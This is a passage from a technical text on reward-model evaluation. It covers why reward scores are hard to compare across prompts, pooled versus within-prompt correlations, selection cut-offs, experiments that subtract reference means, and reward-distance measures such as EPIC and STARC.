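If each prompt has its own unit as well as its own zero, adding scores across prompts is no longer justified, and no other rule can fully replace it. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no satisfactory rule exists when we know only how each person orders the options. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the theorem to welfare numbers whose zero and unit are separate for each person. With at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions in the table. The table follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Its last column concerns the most common way around the theorem, which is to rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 over a fixed set of responses and then add them.

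| Condition | Applied to prompts and policies | Met by adding rescaled scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any possible scores | Yes |
| Ordering | The ranking is complete and has no cycles | Yes |
| Weak Pareto principle | A policy that scores higher on every prompt ranks higher | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two policies depends only on their own scores | No |
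| Non-dictatorship | No single prompt decides every strict preference by itself | Yes |

Knowing the relative sizes of a prompt's gaps is no better than knowing only the order of its responses, because a ratio of gaps involves at least three responses and independence allows only two. With a free zero and a free unit, the scores of two responses can become any two numbers in the same order. For example, multiplying P's scores by 300 and subtracting 600 changes a's score from 3 to 300 and b's from 2 to 0. The only information left is which policy wins on each prompt, so Arrow's original theorem applies.

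Rescaling uses the scores of other responses to choose the unit. In the example, a, b and c become 1, 0.67 and 0, while d and e become 1 and 0, so policy 2 has the higher average, 0.83 to 0.5. If Q also had a terrible response, with a score of −9, that neither policy ever gives, rescaling would give e a score of 0.8 instead of 0, and policy 1 would lead by 0.9 to 0.83. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noted this sensitivity to options that nobody would choose.

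Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, distinguish two versions of the method. The first uses a scale from the worst to the best of all possible options, and it violates independence. The second uses a scale that covers only the options currently available. It satisfies independence, but removing one option can change the order of the others. To defend the second version, they describe a diner who would leave the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. To defend the first, they use an earlier paper's example of five kindergarten children. Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the option with the extra toy, and only a comparison with further outcomes, such as one in which a different child dies,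 shows how little that toy matters.

This is a strong reason to doubt that independence is always desirable, but it does not show that the distance from the worst answer to the best matters equally for every prompt. Rescaling gives a medical question and a greeting the same range of scores, even though the worst answer to the medical question may be dangerous and the worst reply to the greeting is only dull.

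Percentiles, another common substitute, have a similar weakness. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) wanted to weigh the gain from generating more responses against the added delay. They considered it unclear what subtracting a delay from a raw reward would mean, so they replaced each score with the probability that a fresh response from the same language model would score lower. These probabilities need no common zero or unit, but they depend on what the language model usually writes. If percentiles count responses that score no higher, and the example's five responses are equally likely within each prompt, policy 2 leads by 83% to 75%. If the language model instead answers Q with e nine times out of ten, e's percentile rises from 50 to 90, and policy 1 leads by 95% to 83%.

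Arrow's theorem applies more directly to counting wins. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat AI models as candidates and tasks as voters, and use the theorem to explain why benchmarks that combine rankings are sensitive to which models are included. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same sensitivity in a benchmark where they treated measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. They combined the rankings by average rank, which gives the same order as a model's mean win rate against all the others. On a history test, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

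Roberts defends average ranks by arguing that someone who knows only the order of the options has no reason to expect one step between neighbours to be larger than another, so treating the steps as equal is a reasonable guess at their sizes. Gordienko and colleagues prefer to give up universal domain, because real scores follow patterns that rule out some conflicts. One such pattern guarantees that majority votes between pairs of models produce no cycles. It held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tested. Whether reward scores on different prompts follow similar patterns is an empirical question.

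### Pooled variances and correlations

Researchers often check a reward model by correlating its scores with human ratings across many prompts. This pooled correlation changes with the offsets, unlike a difference between two means on the same prompts. Suppose a person rates a, b and c as 5, 4 and 3 out of 10, and d and e as 8 and 7, which matches the reward model's order on both prompts. The pooled correlation is −0.23 for the first model and 0.97 for the second, although the two models predict the same choices.

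To see why, let S be the score and O the rating. Their covariance, which determines the sign of the correlation, has two parts:

Cov(S, O) = covariance of the prompts' mean scores and mean ratings + average covariance within prompts

In the first model this is −1.4 + 0.8 = −0.6, and in the second it is 2.8 + 0.8 = 3.6. Offsets change only the part between prompts. The variance of the scores splits in the same way. The total doubles from 2 to 4 while the part within prompts stays at 1.33, so the share between prompts rises from one third to two thirds. The claim that scores vary more between prompts than within them is therefore meaningless for a model trained only on comparisons within prompts. Offsets also affect how well one can predict a prompt's mean reward.

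Subtracting each prompt's mean from its scores and ratings before correlating them solves this problem. The within-prompt correlation is then 0.98 in both models. This method still assumes that all prompts share a common unit, so tripling P's scores lowers the correlation to 0.95. Computing a separate correlation for each prompt and averaging the results avoids that assumption. If these are rank correlations, only the order of the responses to each prompt is needed.

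A large experiment shows how far apart the pooled and within-prompt figures can be. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses from versions of the language model Llama. GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared GPT-5's ratings with the dataset's reference scores to test whether the ratings could identify the best of the four responses to each prompt.

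| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Share of the possible selection gain | 21.0% |
| Best response picked | 31.6% of prompts |
| Variance between prompts, GPT-5's ratings | 74% |
| Variance between prompts, reference scores | 81% |

GPT-5 achieved about a fifth of the possible selection gain, which is the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. The within-prompt part contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the pooled correlation of 0.47, where 0.26 and 0.19 are the within-prompt variance shares. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts had better responses overall, which makes the pooled correlation look much better but doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

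When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response for each prompt, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82, but GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four responses apart. Recalibrating several judges' ratings with an increasing function raised their pooled correlations by about 23% on average but left the selection gain almost unchanged.

Prompt effects only partly explain the poor selection. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and gave both responses the same rating in 66.5% of pairs. When it compared two responses directly, it achieved 61.2% of the possible gain, compared with 21.1% when it rated the responses in those pairs separately. But some of the pairs were very easy, and direct comparison did worse than separate ratings in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget.

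Landesberg repeated the main test with five judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges, so it overstated how well they agreed with the reference within prompts. But it was still a fair guide to which of these judges to use. Ranking them by pooled correlation gave the same order as ranking them by selection gain, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini.

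That may not carry over to reward models. Landesberg's judges rated each response directly from 0 to 100 and were not fitted to comparisons within prompts, so their average rating for a prompt can reflect a judgment that the responses to it are good or bad. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, comparisons within prompts do not determine this average. If GPT-5's ratings had been scores of that kind, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt could have produced almost any pooled correlation between −0.9 and 0.9 without changing any selection.

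## Cut-offs and selection across prompts

Offsets affect decisions as well as statistics. To build a training set, a developer may score responses to thousands of prompts and keep every response above a cut-off, or keep a fixed share of the whole pool, which is called pooled selection. Both rules compare responses to different prompts. The table applies them to the two-prompt example, along with two rules that make no such comparison. (Thirty percent of five responses is 1.5, which rounds to two.)

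| Rule | First model keeps | Second model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Every response scoring above 0 | a, b, d | d |
| The top 30% of the pool | a, b | d, e |
| The best response to each prompt | a, d | a, d |
| Every pair with a gap of at least 2 | a–c, b–c, d–e | a–c, b–c, d–e |

The claims "b scores above 0" and "b is in the top 30% of the pool" are true in the first model and false in the second, so they are meaningless. The top 30% in the first model and the top 30% in the second have no responses in common.

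Comparisons that link the prompts would determine which responses are in the top 30%, but not which ones score above zero. The cut-off at zero requires training that gives zero a meaning, as in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), where zero is the score of an outside option.

However, an offset keeps each prompt's responses in the same order, so it changes only how many of them are selected. There are ten ways to choose two responses out of five, but shifting P's scores can produce only three of them: a and b, a and d, or d and e.

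Keeping the best response to each prompt avoids the problem, but it keeps one response even when all of them are bad. Pooled selection can drop such a prompt and keep several good responses to another, which is why developers want scores that they can compare across prompts.

### Cut-offs on scores and on gaps

Developers have used pooled selection for years. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, describes a filter that counted training examples in the top quarter of reward-model scores as high quality. For a second filter, the language model itself rated each example. The two filters often gave different results, and Meta kept the examples that either one marked as high quality.

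Offsets don't affect a cut-off on gaps, but the prompts must share a common unit. If Q's noise level is unknown, halving Q's scores is admissible, which reduces the gap between d and e from 2 to 1, so the pair fails the rule in the table. If all prompts share an unknown unit, a fixed cut-off such as 2 is still meaningless, but "keep the half of the pairs with the largest gaps" is meaningful, because changing the unit multiplies every gap by the same number.

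Gap cut-offs can work well for finding reliable predictions. In a test of *WildReward*, a reward model trained on signs of user satisfaction, about half of the pairs had a gap of at least 0.2. The model picked the better response in 87% of these pairs, compared with under 80% of all pairs.

Some pipelines combine both kinds of cut-off. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained language models on pairs of responses from user conversations. It kept a pair only if the rejected response scored at least −1, as a minimum standard of quality, and the gap between the two scores was at most 1, because large gaps often come from unclear prompts. It also required the rejected response to be long. In the example, responses a and b have a gap of 1 under both models, so the pair passes the gap test under both. But b, the rejected response, scores 2 under the first model and −3 under the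 second, so the pair passes the score test only under the first.

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) uses a related method to select prompts instead of responses. It generates several candidate prompts, scores a number of responses to each, and takes the lowest of these scores as the prompt's score. It then keeps the prompt with the highest score. With the first model, it keeps P, whose lowest score is 0, over Q, whose lowest score is −1. With the second model, it keeps Q, because P's lowest score is now −5.

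Such filters do not always help in practice. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied a filter of this kind to HelpSteer3, and two language models trained on the filtered data had average benchmark scores 1.08 and 0.67 points lower than with the full data. The filter combines several conditions, so its use of raw scores may not have caused the drop. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024), filters based on ranks did better than filters based on score thresholds, though the paper warns that the best choice may differ with the task and the reward model.

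On the other hand, *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) sorted a medical dataset by raw score and trained language models on either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring 4,000 examples. With each of five reward models, the high-scoring examples produced the safer language model, though how safe it was depended heavily on the reward model. This consistent advantage would be unlikely if offsets were pure noise and large compared with the real differences. The scores seem to contain some information that is comparable across prompts, even though the reward models cannot have learned it directly from comparisons within prompts.

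### Predicting a prompt's mean reward

If the offsets were arbitrary in practice as well as in theory, the average score of a prompt's responses would be unpredictable. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested this with 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five language models wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and three reward models, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, scored them. They tried to predict the mean score of the 32 responses.

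The prediction used only the prompt. A separate model turned the prompt's text into 1,024 numbers, and a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, was fitted to the mean scores on half of the prompts. The table shows how well the probe predicted the mean scores on the other half. R² is the share of the variance that the predictions explain. It is 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the overall average, and negative for one that does worse. Each range covers the five language models.

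| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B-RM | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM-RM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

For OpenAssistant-RM, a simple probe explains about half of the variance overall and some of the variance within each category. The other two reward models are less predictable. Within mathematics and instruction following, the probe explains little of their variance, and for some language models it does worse than guessing the average.

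Hasanaliyev and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising. They speculate that a network may adopt a single scale, and also that raters may dislike some kinds of response, such as refusals to answer, whatever the prompt. If a reward model learned to give all refusals low scores, its scores would have something in common across prompts.

An offset can be predictable without reflecting quality. If it depended only on prompt length, as in the earlier example, a probe that recovers the length would predict the offset perfectly, but a longer prompt does not make its responses better. A high R² therefore shows that the offsets follow a pattern, but outside evidence is needed to show that the pattern tracks quality.

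The paper's main application doesn't supply that evidence. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the predictions to send each prompt to one of the five language models, weighing each model's expected reward against its cost, and this worked better than always using the same model. But choosing a model this way means comparing the expected rewards of different models on the same prompt, so the offset cancels. The method would work equally well with random offsets, as long as the probe could still predict the differences.

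### Subtracting the mean of reference responses

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested directly whether the offsets help to select better responses. In their protocol, they take a pool of responses that people have rated or a program has checked, and keep a fixed share, usually 30%, with the highest reward scores. They measure the quality of the selection by the mean rating of the kept responses. They separately report how well the scores rank responses to the same prompt, because a reward model may be good at selection across the pool but bad at ranking within a prompt, or the reverse.

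The main pool came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters gave each response a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. The pool had 378 prompts with four responses each, so keeping 30% meant keeping 454 responses. Six reward models of similar size scored the pool, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings of single responses. Only the comparison loss leaves each prompt's offset free, because a loss that penalizes the distance between each score and its rating also fixes the level of each prompt's scores.

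The responses selected using raw scores had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would give a mean of 2.83, and selection by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

They then removed the offsets. For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve reference responses, and subtracted the mean score of these from the score of every response in the pool. This leaves the order within each prompt unchanged. If the offsets had been only noise, subtracting them should have improved the selection, but the mean rating fell for all six models.

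| Reward model | Trained on | Change in mean rating | Share of selection replaced | Mean rating of responses removed | Mean rating of responses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Comparisons | −0.33 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| Skywork-Reward | Comparisons | −0.26 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | −0.15 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 |
| URM | Ratings | −0.15 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 |
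| ArmoRM | Ratings | −0.13 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| DPA | Ratings | −0.07 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 |

The change in mean rating equals the share of responses replaced times the difference in mean rating between those added and those removed. For Skywork-Reward-V2, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. With the subtraction, the third of prompts with the highest-rated responses lost 29 to 102 of the 454 places in the selection, depending on the model, and the third with the lowest-rated responses gained 28 to 91.

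The comparison-trained models lost more on average (0.25 points against 0.11), although their training loss did not constrain the offsets. With three models in each group, this difference may be due to chance. The training data for two of the rating-trained models, ArmoRM and DPA, also included HelpSteer ratings.

The result held in most other tests, and for every share kept from 10% to 70%. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference mean, the best fraction was zero for every model except Tulu 3 on one half of the prompts. Two language models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points. On a test of following exact instructions, the share of selected responses that complied fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On summaries of news articles, five of the six reward models did worse after the subtraction, four of them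 clearly, while ArmoRM was essentially unchanged.

Twelve responses give only a rough estimate of a prompt's mean, so subtracting it adds noise. This could explain some of the loss, but a version that corrected for the noise still lost 0.04 to 0.31 points. A more serious limitation is that the reference mean contains more than the arbitrary offset. If a prompt is easy, both the reference responses and the responses in the pool are good and score highly. Subtracting the reference mean removes this real advantage along with the offset. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt's raw level was more useful than no level, but it cannot separate the useful part of the level from the arbitrary part. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that no set of reference responses could isolate a pure prompt component.

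### Training with correct, permuted and omitted means

To study where useful levels come from, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models that differed only in what the loss said about each prompt's mean. They started from the usual squared error between scores and ratings. For n responses to one prompt with scores r and ratings h, let e be the error r − h for each response. Then

(1/n) Σ e² = (1/n) Σ (e − mean error)² + (mean score − mean rating)²

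The first term on the right depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second only on their general level. Suppose raters give two responses 4 and 2, and a model scores them 3 and 1. The model gets the gap right, but both errors are −1, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1. Only the second term pushes the model to raise both scores by a point.

The team could therefore change the information about levels while keeping the rest of the loss. One version used the correct mean ratings. Another permuted them, so that each prompt got another prompt's mean rating. A third omitted the second term, which leaves the offsets as free as they are under the Bradley–Terry loss. All three used the same 5,239 prompts with four responses each, the same starting networks and the same training settings. The team trained each version five times with different random seeds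 at each of two network sizes (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) and tested them on 1,123 new prompts.

| Network size | Mean ratings in training | Mean rating of the selected 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 3.18 | 73.7% |
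| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Correct means improved the selection by 0.10 to 0.12 points, with some improvement for every seed. The models trained without a mean term ranked responses to the same prompt most accurately, but selected worse responses from the pool. The usual reward-model benchmarks measure only accuracy within prompts, so they would have scored the worse selector higher. Landesberg's experiment showed how the opposite mistake can occur, since the pooled correlation was good although the choices within prompts were poor.

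In another experiment, the team trained on pairs from a later dataset, HelpSteer2, and added a Bradley–Terry model. At the larger size, the selected responses had a mean rating of 3.22 for correct means, 3.16 for omitted means, 3.14 for permuted means and 3.04 for the Bradley–Terry loss. When choosing the best of four responses to one prompt, the Bradley–Terry model trailed the correct-mean model by only 0.02 points, so its 0.18-point deficit in pooled selection must come mostly from how it compared prompts. The comparison with the Bradley–Terry model is less tightly controlled because that model had its own training settings. The versions with permuted and omitted means reused settings chosen for the correct-mean model, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

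Subtracting reference means from these models' scores gives the clearest sign that free offsets can carry information. With the means omitted, the loss gave the network no information about any prompt's level, yet the subtraction lowered the mean rating of its selection from 3.18 to 3.02. (These figures come from retrained models, because the team had lost the original weights.) For the permuted-mean models, which had been trained towards wrong levels, the subtraction lowered the mean rating by only 0.07 points. The network had therefore learned useful levels without being trained on them, and training on wrong levels made them less useful.

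### Where the offsets mislead

In the same study, however, between 34% and 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2 lay between prompts. The estimate for human ratings of the same responses was −1%, which is effectively zero because the method can give slightly negative estimates. The reward models thus scored the responses to some prompts higher overall than the responses to others, while the raters did not. On HelpSteer, where raters did rate the responses to some prompts higher, the between-prompt share was 26% for the ratings and 45% to 65% for eighteen reward models and judges.

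These shares do not measure how bad the selection will be, because applying an increasing function to all the scores can change the share but leaves every selection the same. Free offsets do not fully explain the large shares, since the models trained on ratings had them too (34%, 51% and 57% on HelpSteer2). The responses also contribute. When the team replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond", 44% to 59% of the variance still lay between the original prompts, presumably because responses to the same prompt are similar in topic and style.

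But the large shares show that much of the variation between prompts is something other than helpfulness as raters see it. A further check compared each prompt's mean score on some of its responses with the mean human rating of its other responses. On HelpSteer, the two means correlated at 0.22 to 0.31, not far below the correlation of 0.38 between two sets of human ratings. On HelpSteer2, the correlation was close to zero. The offsets can help to find prompts with better responses only if the pool contains such prompts.

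Prompt length is one source of error. Responses to the longer half of single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2 had lower mean scores under every reward model, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed. A filter that uses raw scores would therefore tend to discard responses to long prompts. Offsets also affected comparisons between language models that answered different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski randomly assigned five language models to four mixes of prompts, twenty times. Ranking the models by raw mean score gave a different order from the ranking on all prompts in 0 to 12 of the twenty assignments, depending on the reward model.

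Fixed cut-offs transferred badly to a new dataset. Cut-offs chosen to keep 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-offs kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models, up to twice the intended share. Part of this increase may be legitimate, since HelpSteer2 has different responses and raters, and its responses may be better. The responses kept there had mean ratings of about 3.2 to 3.4, similar to those kept on HelpSteer. However, for two models the share of kept responses with ratings below 2 rose by more than five percentage points in at least one test, so a fixed cut-off doesn't guarantee a constant standard.

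*WildReward* reports another weakness of comparison-trained models. The paper aims for scores that allow "a unified score threshold to filter out unacceptable responses", whatever the prompt. Its test set had 948 responses from real conversations, each received either well or badly by the user. The test measured the probability that a well-received response scores higher than a badly received one, usually to a different prompt. The *WildReward* model, trained on satisfaction levels, did much better than several models trained on comparisons.

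This supports the idea that ratings provide information about levels that comparisons lack. But the test used the same source of conversations and the same automatic labelling as *WildReward*'s training data, which gave the model an advantage. It was not a better selector in the HelpSteer test, where its selection had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models, and it lost 0.17 points when the team subtracted reference means.

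Better selection has not yet been shown to produce better language models. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data by raw scores and by scores with the reference mean subtracted, keeping 30% each time. The two selections shared just under half of their examples. They trained a small language model on each selection with direct preference optimization, and two judge models compared the resulting models. Neither judge preferred either model by more than 51% to 49%.

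The null result is only weak evidence against large practical benefits. Both trained models won just 50% to 51% of comparisons with the language model they started from, so training had hardly any visible effect with either selection. The judges were also unreliable. When the order of the two responses was swapped, one judge gave the same verdict on about a quarter of the prompts and the other on about a tenth. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the test establishes neither a difference nor equivalence.

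### When a reward model ignores the prompt

When comparing responses across prompts, a reward model may also take little account of the prompts. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from the training data of a high-scoring reward model and replaced their prompts with random ones. The gaps between the two responses' rewards stayed centered near their original values, even though neither response now answered the question.

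The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because most responses differ from one record to the next. A network can widen the score gap in many records by learning the typical features of chosen responses, without learning what makes a response suit its prompt. Mao and colleagues trained on a dataset where the chosen response was the longer one in four out of five records, and found that ordinary training quickly led the network to score longer responses higher.

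They therefore split each gap into a part that depends only on the two responses and a part that also depends on the prompt. To find the prompt-free part, they compute the pair's gap under many prompts and search for the number that, when subtracted from every gap, makes the average predicted probability 50%. Training then prioritizes pairs whose prompt-free part is small, so the network has to learn from the prompt. On RewardBench, this raised average accuracy from 72% to 82% for one network and from 66% to 75% for another.

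A common scale across prompts is useful only if it measures the right thing. A model that ignored prompts would give each response the same score whatever the question, so all prompts would share one scale, with no arbitrary shifts between them. Its scores might look suitable for pooled selection, but "a scores higher than d" would mean only that a looks more like a typical chosen response, perhaps because it is longer.

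Mao and colleagues' test uses the gap between two responses' scores, so any change that affects both equally cancels out. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar test on the scores themselves. Replacing the prompt with a random one lowered the average score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations across their six models. Responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four others 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

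The two findings concern different models, but they are compatible. Suppose responses a and b score 3 and 2 with prompt P, but 0 and −1 with an unrelated prompt. Both scores drop in response to the mismatch, but the gap between them is still 1. Raters never compared a response under its own prompt with the same response under another, so the size of this drop also comes from what the network learned beyond its comparisons.

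### Undetermined and uninformative offsets

None of these experiments refutes the proof that comparisons within prompts cannot determine the offsets. Many models fit the data equally well, and the experiments concern which of them training happens to produce.

Training doesn't set each prompt's offset at random. The network starts as a language model that already represents a lot about prompts and responses, and what it learns from one prompt carries over to others. If it learns from comparisons to score accurate answers above inaccurate ones, it may give high scores to every answer to a prompt when all of them are accurate. The same mechanism can produce misleading offsets, for example if the network has learned to associate long prompts with poor answers.

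Subtracting each prompt's reference mean from its scores illustrates the proof with real reward models. The raw and adjusted scores of Skywork-Reward-V2 predict the same choice probabilities for every pair of responses to the same prompt. But the two versions disagree about half of the selected responses, and the raw version selects better ones according to human ratings. The subtracted offsets were therefore informative about the ratings, even though the comparisons did not determine them.

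No amount of comparison data can establish that a selected set contains the best 30% of the responses. A developer with ratings can report that the 30% this reward model scored highest had a mean rating of 3.3, against 2.8 for the whole pool. That claim is about the ratings of a particular set of responses, so changing the scale of the reward scores cannot alter it. The ratings provide the common scale that the comparisons lack, assuming that a 3 for one prompt means the same as a 3 for another.

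Such a result applies to one reward model and one kind of pool. A developer selecting across prompts needs to test the model they will use on rated responses like those in the pool, because neither a low loss nor a high benchmark score guarantees good offsets. Among nine scorers in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy did not produce the best selection from HelpSteer.

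## Comparing and combining scores from different reward models

Developers often have several reward models to choose from, and sometimes use more than one at once. If model A gives an answer a score of 5 and model B gives it a 3, this does not show that A rates the answer more highly, because each model has its own prompt offsets. For example, the two Skywork models gave scores of 0.5625 and 13.6875 to the same correct answer to the apple problem.

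Gaps between scores are easier to compare than the scores themselves, but the models may also have different units. If model A learned from careful raters and model B from hurried ones, the same difference in quality produces a smaller gap in B's scores.

A shared range of numbers does not guarantee a shared unit either. In *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI models scored generated videos from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.203 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.500 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, more than seven times as large. Giving the models written criteria brought the figures closer together, to 0.275 and 1.158, but Gemini's was still about four times as large. A small spread may mean that a model uses only part of the scale, or that it fails to detect differences between videos. These models rated videos on request and were not Bradley–Terry models, but if their scores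 had been added together, Gemini's would have determined the result in most cases.

### Comparisons that survive a change of scale

A developer could replace either model with an equally good version, so the result of a meaningful comparison must stay the same when the scores of A and B are transformed separately. The table sorts the usual comparisons by the families of transformations that leave their results unchanged. All but the last two comparisons use only score differences or order within prompts.

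| Comparison of two models | Meaningful in families |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy (share of pairs that a model orders as the raters did) | 1 to 5 |
| Rank correlation within prompts | 1 to 5 |
| Linear correlation for each prompt, averaged over prompts | 1 to 4 |
| Linear correlation over all prompts, after subtracting each prompt's mean | 1 to 3 |
| Average difference between the two models' gaps | 1 and 2 |
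| Linear correlation of raw scores over all prompts | 1 |
| Average difference between the two models' scores | None |

Pairwise accuracy is robust but coarse. Two models that each order 80% of pairs correctly may make the same mistakes, or they may disagree on up to 40% of the pairs. Accuracy and rank correlation also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. If one model scores a, b and c at 3, 2 and 0 and another scores them at 9, 4 and 0, both rank correlation and agreement on pairs are perfect, while the linear correlation is 0.97. This difference matters to a developer who trains a language model on the scores, because the gaps affect training.

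### Distances between standardised rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning have looked for a single number that measures how different two reward functions are. The plain distance between their scores is a bad choice because it can be large when the functions rank responses in the same order and tiny when they don't. Suppose one function scores two responses 3 and 2, and another scores them 300 and 200. The scores are far apart, although both functions rank the first response higher. Scores of 0.01 and 0 are very close to scores of 0 and 0.01, but they put the responses in opposite orders.

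The older method of evaluating a learned reward was to train an agent on it and watch what the agent did. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent still goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome for the user. Comparing the reward functions directly would catch the error.

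Their distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), has two steps. The first puts each reward function into a standard form. If an agent takes action a in state s and reaches state s′, the standardised reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, A and S′ are random states and actions, E is the average over them, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The formula removes the effect of potential shaping, which adds and subtracts a number for each state. If shaping lowers every reward from state s by 5, it also lowers the average reward from s by 5, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The other two terms cancel changes tied to the state the agent reaches and any constant added to every reward.

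A chatbot that gives one response has no later rewards, so we can set γ to zero. The formula then becomes

C(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − average score of responses to x

In the two-prompt example, with equal weight on each response, P's scores become 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and Q's remain 1 and −1. The second model, with P's raw scores 5 points lower, gives the same five numbers.

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of standardised rewards and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Multiplying all of one model's scores by a positive number doesn't change the distance, so EPIC distances are meaningful in families 1 to 3. They are not meaningful in family 4, where tripling only P's scores is admissible but gives a distance of 0.18 from the original model.

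Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward function. With γ at zero, the regret under R is at most 16K times the size of R times the distance. K is larger when the sample of responses used for the comparison poorly covers the responses that trained agents give. If optimisation makes a response 1,000 times as common as it was in the sample, K is at least 1,000 and the guarantee is very weak. A large offset also increases the size of R but not the regret, so one should remove offsets before calculating the bound.

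Standardising has practical difficulties too. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that standardising evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. For example, a chatbot's reward model would have to score poems as answers to arithmetic questions if responses were drawn without regard to the prompt. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that the exact calculation needs every possible step and is feasible only in small environments. Sampling responses to each prompt from a language model avoids both problems, but the distance then depends on which language model is used.

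*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) generalises the approach to a class of distances. One removes the changes that never affect the order of policies, divides the result by its size, and then measures an ordinary distance. In the example, the five standardised scores have a Euclidean length of 2.58 (the square root of the sum of their squares). Dividing by this length gives 0.52, 0.13, −0.65, 0.39 and −0.39, and these values are the same whatever the offsets and the shared unit. For single responses, EPIC equals half the Euclidean distance between two such lists.

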